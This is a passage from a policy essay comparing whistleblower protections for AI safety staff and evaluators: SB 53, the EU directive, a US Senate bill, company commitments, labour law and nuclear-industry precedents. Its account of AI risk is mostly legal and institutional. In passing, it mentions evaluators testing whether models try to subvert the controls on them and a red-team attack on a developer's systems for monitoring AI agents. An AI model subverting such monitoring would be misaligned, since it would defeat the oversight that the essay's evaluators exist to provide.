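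Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations if too many people could claim protection. The worry about secrets is reasonable, but the law already addressed most of it by protecting reports to officials and managers, not to journalists, and by exempting reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests. A contractor who used those channels would be no more likely than an employee to expose a secret.

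Workers covered by SB 53 may report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so the Public Press goes too far when it lists the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. The definition of a critical safety incident does mostly require actual harm, but the law uses that definition to decide who is covered, not what they may report. The newspaper's criticism of the high threshold is fairer, although the threshold is slightly lower than in an earlier version of the bill, which required a risk to more than 100 people.

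### The European directive

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive covers a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report.

A worker who sues under the directive has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The law presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months (Ganz and Koch, 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). If the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger, she may go to the press. American whistleblower laws rarely allow this, and Ganz and Koch advise against copying the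 rule because it has no American precedent.

The directive protects reports of breaches, not of dangers in general. This limit matters less than it does in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger would often be a breach. The larger problem is that a researcher employed in San Francisco could send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but would probably struggle to sue her American employer in a European court if it dismissed her for doing so.

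### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties, would create a national right for current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, regardless of its computing power or revenue. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths required.

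Under the bill, a worker would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue her employer in federal court and ask for a jury. This limits her dependence on officials, because a slow or unwilling department could delay her case by only six months. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer could not use an earlier contract to force her into private arbitration. That is an advantage over SB 53, because federal law generally makes employers' arbitration agreements enforceable and leaves states little power to forbid them.

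Workers could miss the deadline for complaining to the Labor Department. The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but its complaint procedure comes from an aviation safety law that gives workers 90 days. A worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore lose the right to complain, and with it the chance to go to court. Congress should write a longer complaint period into the bill.

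The phrase about failing to respond appropriately is another weakness. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. That somewhat overstates the problem, since the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the company has failed to respond. But the phrase could seriously weaken protection for duty speech. A researcher who tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it has not yet given the company a chance to deal with it. If the manager fires her the next morning, the company could argue that it had not failed to respond when she made her report. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve this.

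They would also extend the bill to outside evaluators. As the bill stands, a METR employee has rights against METR but not against OpenAI, because OpenAI does not employ her. Their amendment would cover anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. It would probably have covered METR's staff during the Hugging Face inquiry.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment adds contractors, but the original bill already covers them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal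 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

At the start of December neither version was law. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported in late November that lawmakers hoped to finish the defence bill by the end of the year and much of the argument was about chip exports. If the final text leaves out the whistleblower amendment, its sponsors will probably have to start again in January. They would still have a fair chance, since their bill has supporters in both parties, including Representative Jay Obernolte.

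The table compares the four laws and proposals. The column for the federal bill also describes the defence amendment in its main points.

| | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | No | No | Only against whoever pays them for the work | Yes, if they learn of a breach through their work |
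| What they may report | Breaches of any law | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
| Duty speech | Expressly protected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | The worker shows that her report contributed to the harm. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Same | Same | The worker shows a report and a harm. The employer must justify the harm |
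| Remedies | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders, legal fees and other state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
| Confidentiality agreements | Company rules cannot block protected reports, but may protect trade secrets | Contracts cannot block protected reports | Contracts cannot waive the rights | Contracts cannot waive the rights, and necessary disclosures do not breach them |

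### How often workers win

The record of similar rights in finance is discouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Workers won 3.6% of cases at the initial Labor Department investigation and 6.5% of their appeals to the department's judges.

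Some of the claims were surely weak, so those rates do not mean that over 90% of the workers had suffered retaliation and lost anyway. The rates also exclude settlements, which can give a worker much of what she wanted. But Moberly found that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senator Grassley and another senator that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, eight years after it passed the law. AI developers also have subsidiaries, contractors and partner nonprofits, so a vague definition of who is covered could lead to similar dismissals.

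A right can still be useful if it discourages retaliation before any case begins. The best-known evidence on what happens to people who expose fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases that named the employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties.

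That sample leaves out people who raised a problem quietly and got it fixed, so 82% is far too high an estimate for everyone who speaks up. Many of the frauds also came to light before Sarbanes-Oxley could have helped. The study is better evidence that people who blew the whistle publicly suffered badly for it, and that protecting them may not be enough. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

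None of the AI laws in the table offers whistleblowers a reward. A reward would be hard to design, because preventing a disaster doesn't recover stolen money that could be shared with the person who gave the warning.

### Why motive is hard to prove

In a retaliation case, the worker has to show why her employer acted against her, but the employer controls most of the evidence. It helps her considerably if the burden of proof shifts to the employer once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, as it does under section 4712. The employer should then lose if disappearing messages make its explanation impossible to verify.

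She still has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, usually by pointing to how soon the dismissal followed. Timing is weaker evidence for safety researchers because they raise concerns so often. If a researcher makes protected reports at random, about once a month on average, the chance that she made at least one in the 90 days before any given date is about 95%. For an engineer who makes one every two years on average, it is about 12%. A dismissal soon after a report is therefore fairly good evidence of retaliation in the engineer's case but almost no evidence of it in the researcher's.

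Ganz and Koch propose that the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as a 2023 California law already does for some claims. Based on the figures above, the presumption would cover nearly every dismissal of a safety researcher, including those made for legitimate reasons. Developers would object, but they could rebut the presumption with evidence of the real reason. In practice, it would work much like the model licence condition's duty to give written reasons, except that the developer would give them to a court.

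Someone accused of leaking would find it hard to win under any of these laws, because they protect reports to particular recipients and an outside evaluator is not one of them. If OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak for how he communicated with METR, as he says it told him, proving that motive would not be enough for him to win under SB 53 or the federal bill. He would have to show that an internal warning or another protected report also contributed to his dismissal.

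### What a restructuring leaves untouched

A personal right does almost nothing to stop a developer from closing a safety team. The developer can say that it would have reorganised the team regardless of any report, and this will often be true. A researcher who could prove that her manager selected her for redundancy because of a warning might win compensation, but a court would be unlikely to recreate her team. Someone who resigns because her team lacks computing power would find it even harder to sue. Jan Leike complained of such a shortage when he left OpenAI's Superalignment team.

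Reassignment is a little easier to challenge, since the federal bill forbids demotion and other discrimination. But a move to another senior job at the same salary may not look like a demotion, and the worker may lose no money. Federal law on mass layoffs also offers little help, because it generally requires notice only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. A developer could close a team of 30 without having to give that notice.

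A personal right also leaves the worker to decide whether to pursue the case, and she may reasonably care more about her own future than about the model. She can settle for a large payment in return for keeping quiet about the dispute. The settlement could not stop her from reporting a danger to the authorities under these laws, but it would end the case that might have made the evidence public. An inspector enforcing a licence condition could continue after she settled.

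### Money and visas

Lost wages are an awkward measure of the harm at AI developers because much of the pay is equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, doubling it would give a dismissed engineer between about $479,000 and $624,000 for each year out of work. That is roughly her ordinary pay, so the double award would not penalise the company much, and she could still lose shares that had risen in value. A court might well include the equity, but the law on unvested shares is unsettled. Congress could remove the doubt by naming equity in the bill.

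Foreign workers may have to leave the country before they can sue. A dismissed employee on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave, while the federal bill would let the Labor Department take 180 days before she could sue. Ganz and Koch propose letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their claims. SB 53 lets a court issue a temporary order if a worker meets a similar standard, and requires it to consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff. If the court quickly ordered her reinstatement, she might keep her visa as well as her job.

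These claims cost the developer little. In the invented licensing example, a safety lead's $3 million claim had an expected cost of $600,000, while the company would save $20 million by dismissing her. At the 3.6% success rate that Moberly found, the expected cost falls to $108,000. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a developer with revenue of $3 billion a month, the maximum penalty would be $360 million, and a 5.6% chance of paying it would be about enough to outweigh the $20 million gain.

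However, under their proposal the Secretary of Labor would decide whether to impose that penalty, which is large enough to deter the developer. Supporters of personal rights don't want deterrence to depend on an official's decision. Congress could instead let a court award a smaller share of revenue to the worker herself. An award of 0.3% of revenue, or $108 million, would outweigh the gain if she had at least a 19% chance of winning.

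### Where a personal right does better

A personal right is most valuable when the government does not want to act. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes it easy to imagine an administration that sees a cautious safety researcher as an obstacle and ignores a breach of the condition meant to protect her. With a personal right, she could take her own claim to a judge and perhaps a jury. She could still pursue it if the regulator forgave the developer's breaches in exchange for something else.

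A personal legal right also covers more employers. The federal bill would apply to a start-up with ten employees and to a developer that had never sold anything to a government. And it would compensate the worker, which a fine or a suspended licence does not do by itself.

These advantages apply best to the familiar case of someone fired for taking a specific warning to an authority. For speech that is part of an employee's job, they depend on wording that only section 1102.5 now has. Neither a court nor a licensing authority can do much for a team that loses its computing power, unless someone has already made a binding promise to provide it.

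## The case for company commitments and staff bargaining

Company commitments and staff bargaining don't need a new law, which is an advantage while the main federal bills are stuck in Congress. A developer can promise its safety team a budget or its evaluators access. Supporters of company commitments think this is faster than regulation, and that developers know better than officials which secrets need protecting. Supporters of staff organising doubt that companies will keep such promises unprompted, but think researchers are scarce enough to insist that they do.

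### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

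Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). An employee who does so has good evidence that the company authorised the conversation, so Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss her for the contact alone. But the encouragement does not prohibit retaliation, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

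Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they may not, for example, own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

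On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, as Apollo explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

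These pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it expects broader access in 2027. They are still a large improvement on the summer's Hugging Face inquiry, in which outside researchers had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

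OpenAI's rules on conversations with outside assessors could both help and harm its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Approved employees at least know that they may talk, but an employee who is not on the list and wants to complain about her managers would have to let the company know that she had come forward. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but that does not help an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

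### Who can enforce the promises

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR, through its agreement with Anthropic and by complaining publicly | METR had published one assessment from inside the company |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | The assessors, who at Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI had signed four agreements, and Transluce was due to start work |
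| External evaluation under the White House Accord | Nobody in court | Anthropic and OpenAI had both engaged evaluators |
| Policies against retaliation | Mainly the company itself | OpenAI and Anthropic had both published promises |

Evaluators are better placed than staff to enforce these promises, because they have negotiated agreements and can publish complaints. But they may not use this power fully. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it challenged.

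Six companies signed the White House Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord, so the pledge may have had some effect. But the pledge is voluntary, so neither an employee nor an evaluator that loses its access can sue under it.

Staff have to rely mainly on published company policies. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and offers an anonymous hotline. In its Responsible Scaling Policy that year, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. It also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, which addresses the problem Daniel Kokotajlo had at OpenAI.

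An employee might argue in court that such a policy is part of her employment contract. But she has probably signed an agreement allowing the company to dismiss her at any time, and California courts usually give that agreement priority. The company can also withdraw the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security unless a change materially affected its business plans. The California Supreme Court held that the company could end the policy even if no such change had occurred. Because the promise had no fixed duration, the company only had to give reasonable notice and not take away benefits its managers had already earned.

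State law sets a minimum that companies cannot withdraw. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel for covered staff and to give monthly updates to the person who made the report. A developer could bind itself further by putting its promises to staff in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, which for OpenAI is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a framework. The developer could still rewrite the framework, but would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

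Somebody also has to notice when a company breaks its commitments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Adding one evaluator with permission to review dismissals of safety staff would fix this cheaply.

### Why developers want to keep control

The best argument for company commitments is that they can take effect quickly. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, less than two months after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, whereas Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Voluntary access was also producing results before the September pledges. In March 2026 METR reported on a test that Anthropic had no legal duty to invite, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks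 attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies can also try several arrangements before one becomes law. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to learn from these evaluations. A legislature that fixed the rules now would have to guess how long an assessment takes or which internal messages an evaluator needs. According to Lawfare, Amodei has argued for a mix of voluntary action and government rules that intervene "as surgically as possible".

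Developers also know better than officials which details would help a rival. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. An official without technical expertise might have let through a harmful detail without recognising it.

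The same concern explains why companies want to be free to dismiss people quickly. One employee could give a competitor or a hostile government a design that took years to develop, and a warning would come too late to prevent this. The company may also be unable to defend itself in public, because explaining what someone leaked could spread the secret further. This is the most charitable explanation for OpenAI's silence about its October dismissals.

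But the model licence condition would already let a company lock out a suspect at once and show its proof to an inspector in confidence. Evaluators have safeguards for secrets too. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy and limits who sees what, as it describes in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). Evaluators might still leak, so Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose security checks on them and loss of official status for those that mishandle secrets, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

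### Anthropic's pause pledge

The Responsible Scaling Policy is also the best test of how long a company keeps a costly promise. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

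The change has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead and leave the world no safer. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the pledge, and a pledge to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic did not need permission from anyone outside the company to remove the pledge.

Anthropic had made a smaller change earlier. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old approach and that it had defined the dangerous capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. It had not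 included the detailed warning signs it originally promised. The main list of policy changes did not mention the commitment's removal, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

Supporters of company commitments can reply that protecting staff disadvantages a developer much less than pausing does. A developer that gives written reasons for a dismissal does not fall behind its rivals, so it has less reason to abandon the promise. I think this is largely right about ordinary disputes. It is weaker when a researcher's objection could delay an important model, because protecting her then has some of the same disadvantages as a pause.

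OpenAI's pilots are more troubling evidence, because evaluator access is also fairly cheap to provide and the company offered much less than Altman had promised nine weeks earlier. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, so it may still keep the promise. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and argue that a company under voluntary rules shares only what it wants. Even Amodei no longer thinks that transparency rules are enough. He wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block dangerous models, according to The Decoder.

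### What labour law protects

Staff could hold a company to its promises by acting together. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities", which generally means two or more employees acting together, or one acting on behalf of others, to improve their pay or working conditions. Employees do not need a union to be protected. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had illegally fired seven non-union machinists for walking out because their workshop was bitterly cold.

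Safety researchers have a harder case when they are worried about the public rather than about themselves. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, decided that the law did not protect them because their concern was for the residents. But in *Misericordia Hospital v. NLRB* (1980), a federal appeals court protected a nurse fired for helping to write a critical report for the hospital's accreditation body. That report dealt with staffing, which affected the nurses' work as well as their patients.

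The table applies this distinction to demands safety staff might make. Its answers are estimates, because no court appears to have ruled on these demands at an AI developer.

| Demand | Does the law protect staff who make it together? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons before a dismissal | Yes | Discipline is a working condition |
| More people for an overworked safety team | Probably | It affects workload |
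| Guarantees for researchers whose work AI may take over | Yes | It concerns job security |
| More computing power for safety tests | Uncertain | Staff need it for their work, but it is also a choice about research priorities |
| Cancelling the release of a dangerous model | Probably not | It mainly concerns the public |

Staff can improve their chances by explaining how a danger affects their own work. For example, a team could object that a launch date forces it to work nights and sign off tests it has not finished. Staff also have to be careful about what they say in public. In 2017 a federal appeals court let a Jimmy John's franchise fire workers who had campaigned for sick leave with posters suggesting that ill employees were making its sandwiches. The court considered the posters a disloyal attack on the product. A developer could make a similar argument about staff who publicly call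 its model unsafe. The Act also does not give staff a right to publish trade secrets.

Employees may also strike over working conditions. The company cannot legally fire them for striking, but it can hire permanent replacements unless the strike is a response to the company's breach of labour law. If employees strike only to protect the public, the law probably doesn't protect them from being fired.

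Enforcement depends on officials because workers cannot take these claims to court themselves. A worker has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, and the Board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay but cannot fine the company, and for most of 2025 it had too few members to decide cases.

### Why senior safety staff are outside the law

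The Act does not protect supervisors. In 1947, shortly after the Supreme Court allowed foremen at the Packard car company to unionise, Congress excluded supervisors because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who manage their workforce. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement in exercising powers such as hiring, dismissing, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy.

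A safety lead with her own team is therefore probably unprotected, although she may be the person whose objection matters most. The model licence condition would give her more authority, which makes her more likely to lose protection. Directing AI agents would probably not make a researcher a supervisor, because the definition concerns authority over other employees. The law also does little for outside evaluators, because the developer does not employ them.

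### What staff groups have achieved

Technology workers have sometimes changed a company's decisions without a recognised union. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned within days. The OpenAI case is the clearest evidence of researchers' bargaining power, but Microsoft had offered them jobs and their shares were at stake. The employees also used that power against a board that was trying to control the chief executive, so organised staff will not always favour more oversight.

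Other protests have led to dismissals, as in April 2024, when Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 show that scarce skills do not protect individual safety researchers, and the news reports describe no strike by their colleagues. Supporters of organising reply that three people are much easier to dismiss than a large group with a plan. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff now helps employees who want to organise, but no frontier developer appears to have signed a collective agreement that protects safety work.

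Whether threats to resign can prevent a dismissal depends heavily on how many people make them. In the invented licensing example, a developer saves $20 million by dismissing its safety lead. Suppose each colleague who leaves in protest costs the company $5 million before it can replace her, and the company sees a 50% chance that those who threaten to leave will do so. Each threat then has an expected cost of $2.5 million, so threats from nine colleagues would make the dismissal cost more than it saves. If the dispute were over a model worth $5 billion, more than 2,000 people would have to make the same threat. The real number might be lower, because losing a whole team does more damage than losing the same people one at a time.

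Staff at different developers could also work together on the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge. For example, researchers at OpenAI could refuse to build a model whose reasoning humans cannot read, on condition that researchers at Anthropic refuse too. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, largely exempts unions that act alone in their members' interests. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court denied that exemption to a union that had joined with employers to keep out competitors. A pact that executives had quietly encouraged would risk losing the exemption for the same reason, and one with no clear link to working conditions might not qualify either.

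### Automation and bargaining power

Researchers can make these threats only while companies need their work. METR's November assessment described Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly, and NPR reports that it has raised concern about how close developers are to automating the work entirely. Outsiders cannot judge this well because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Even partial automation would weaken the researchers' position. If AI halved the company's loss from each departure in the invented example, 17 colleagues would have to threaten to leave instead of nine.

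Supporters of organising answer that this is a reason to act now. Researchers who do not worry much about catastrophe could join because they fear losing their jobs, and the law protects joint demands about job security. Staff could also use their current bargaining power to obtain a written agreement. Federal courts enforce contracts between employers and unions. A company can change a policy on its own, but it needs the union's agreement to change a contract during its term. But such contracts often last about three years, so staff might have to negotiate the next one when the company needs far fewer of them.

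## Whether such conditions have protected staff in other industries

No government has yet imposed anything like the model licence condition on an AI developer, so the best evidence about it comes from industries whose safety staff have had legal protection for years. In American nuclear power, a company can lose its licence for retaliating against a worker. American aircraft makers employ people who certify aircraft on the government's behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. European banks need their board's approval to remove a head of risk, and European companies may not dismiss a data protection officer for doing their job.

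### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors. Section 50.7 of its regulations forbids licence holders, applicants and their contractors from retaliating against workers who report a suspected breach of nuclear safety rules, refuse to take part in one, or testify about one. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the NRC can punish retaliation by refusing, suspending or revoking a licence, or by imposing a fine. The worker also has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay her damages. The NRC (2007) clarified that it could fine contractors as well as licence holders.

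Quality inspectors in the nuclear industry report problems as part of their job, so courts and Congress had to decide early whether the law protects such reports. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), a federal appeals court ruled that the law protects inspectors who report problems only to their employer. Another appeals court disagreed the same year. Congress settled the dispute in 1992 by expressly protecting reports to an employer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act could copy that provision.

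A separate rule from 1970, Appendix B, protects the inspectors' position in the company. Its main requirement, quoted in slides from the NRC (2009), is that quality-assurance staff have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that they are carried out. These staff must report to a manager senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when either conflicts with safety. Appendix B sets no minimum budget, so NRC inspectors have to judge what is sufficient.

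Both rules were in force at the Millstone power station in Connecticut while its managers punished workers who raised concerns. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) reports that the company's own studies had found similar problems since 1991, including a tendency to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them. The NRC had confirmed many of the workers' complaints and taken enforcement action, but the company still handled concerns ineffectively.

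NRC staff reviewed ten years of complaints about Millstone and found that people had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the regulator. The staff concluded that the company's internal system was not working. That seems right, since other evidence supported it, but a count of complaints is a poor measure on its own because a plant with no complaints might treat its workers well or frighten them into silence.

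By October 1996 all three Millstone reactors had stopped running, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made better treatment of staff a condition of restarting any of them. The company had to write a plan for dealing with safety concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had to hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The organisation could not include anyone who had worked on the activities it would oversee. Its members could investigate alleged harassment, survey employees and, once they had security clearance, go anywhere on the site. They reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every three months.

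The order also set out what the overseers should do if a worker brought them a safety concern. They would first encourage her to tell the company and, if she refused, to tell the NRC. If she refused that too, they would pass the concern to the NRC themselves. They had to limit who learned her name but could not withhold it from the NRC. An AI regulator could use almost the same procedure for staff who approach an evaluator, though it might drop the first step for someone who fears her managers.

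The company hired Little Harbor Consultants. In May 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed that conditions for staff had improved enough to support restarting one reactor, provided that the consultants stayed (NRC staff paper, 1999). It lifted the order in early 1999, again on condition that the consultants' oversight continued (NRC meeting transcript). In his vote on the order, Commissioner Diaz agreed that the company had kept up a good working environment for seven months with little involvement from the consultants (NRC, 1999).

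Millstone is the best evidence that a licence condition can change how a company treats its safety staff. But it is only one case, the NRC was judging the success of its own order, and seven months is a short trial. The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) reports an interview in which an executive of Dominion Energy, the station's later owner, said the company still had an employee concerns programme. A survey of the workers would be better evidence.

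The shutdown probably mattered more than any fine. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, for safety problems that had built up over the years. But the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group that often criticises the NRC, reports that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company. The NRC's decision was also unusually easy because the reactors were already off, so it did not have to cut anyone's electricity over the treatment of a few employees. An AI regulator would have similar leverage over a model awaiting release, but much less over one that hospitals already use.

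Ordinary retaliation cases bring much smaller penalties. In 2020 the NRC ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, to pay $606,942 over its treatment of two employees who had raised concerns. The company contested the order. The penalty equalled roughly half an hour of the company's revenue, which was about $10.2 billion that year. The NRC appears never to have revoked a reactor's operating licence for retaliation.

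### The rewriting of nuclear rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The protections for staff have so far survived. An unofficial copy of Appendix B that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026 still required independence from cost and schedule. Section 50.7 is not among the major changes in the reactor proposal that the NRC published in July 2026. The eCFR, the government's online code, still listed the same sanctions that month in a parallel rule for newer types of reactor licence.

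But the NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let some new plants choose an alternative to Appendix B called Appendix T. In its explanation of the new appendix, the NRC promises authority and freedom from management to people who carry out independent assessments, but it does not repeat the promise of independence from cost and schedule. The difference could matter to an inspector who works on the project every day and is not an independent assessor. Under Appendix T, the NRC might also stop overseeing some suppliers.

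The industry has reasonable grounds for wanting a change. Appendix B has had no substantial update since 1970, and many suppliers outside the nuclear industry are unfamiliar with it. *21st-Century Nuclear Needs 21st-Century Standards*, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the old rule with an exceptional safety record but argues for a more flexible approach. That argument does not require weaker protection for inspectors, so the NRC could modernise the technical requirements and keep the clause on cost and schedule.

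The more immediate danger is a shortage of people to enforce the rules. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported in October 2026 that the NRC was losing staff unusually fast and that the White House wanted to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Retaliation cases need experienced investigators because they depend on managers' motives.

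The NRC is also reducing the role of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. Under a rule published on 17 November, the committee would lose its power to recommend new regulations and get a response within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The rule does not affect section 50.7, but it would leave fewer independent experts who could notice if safety staff at the plants had stopped raising problems.

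### Aviation

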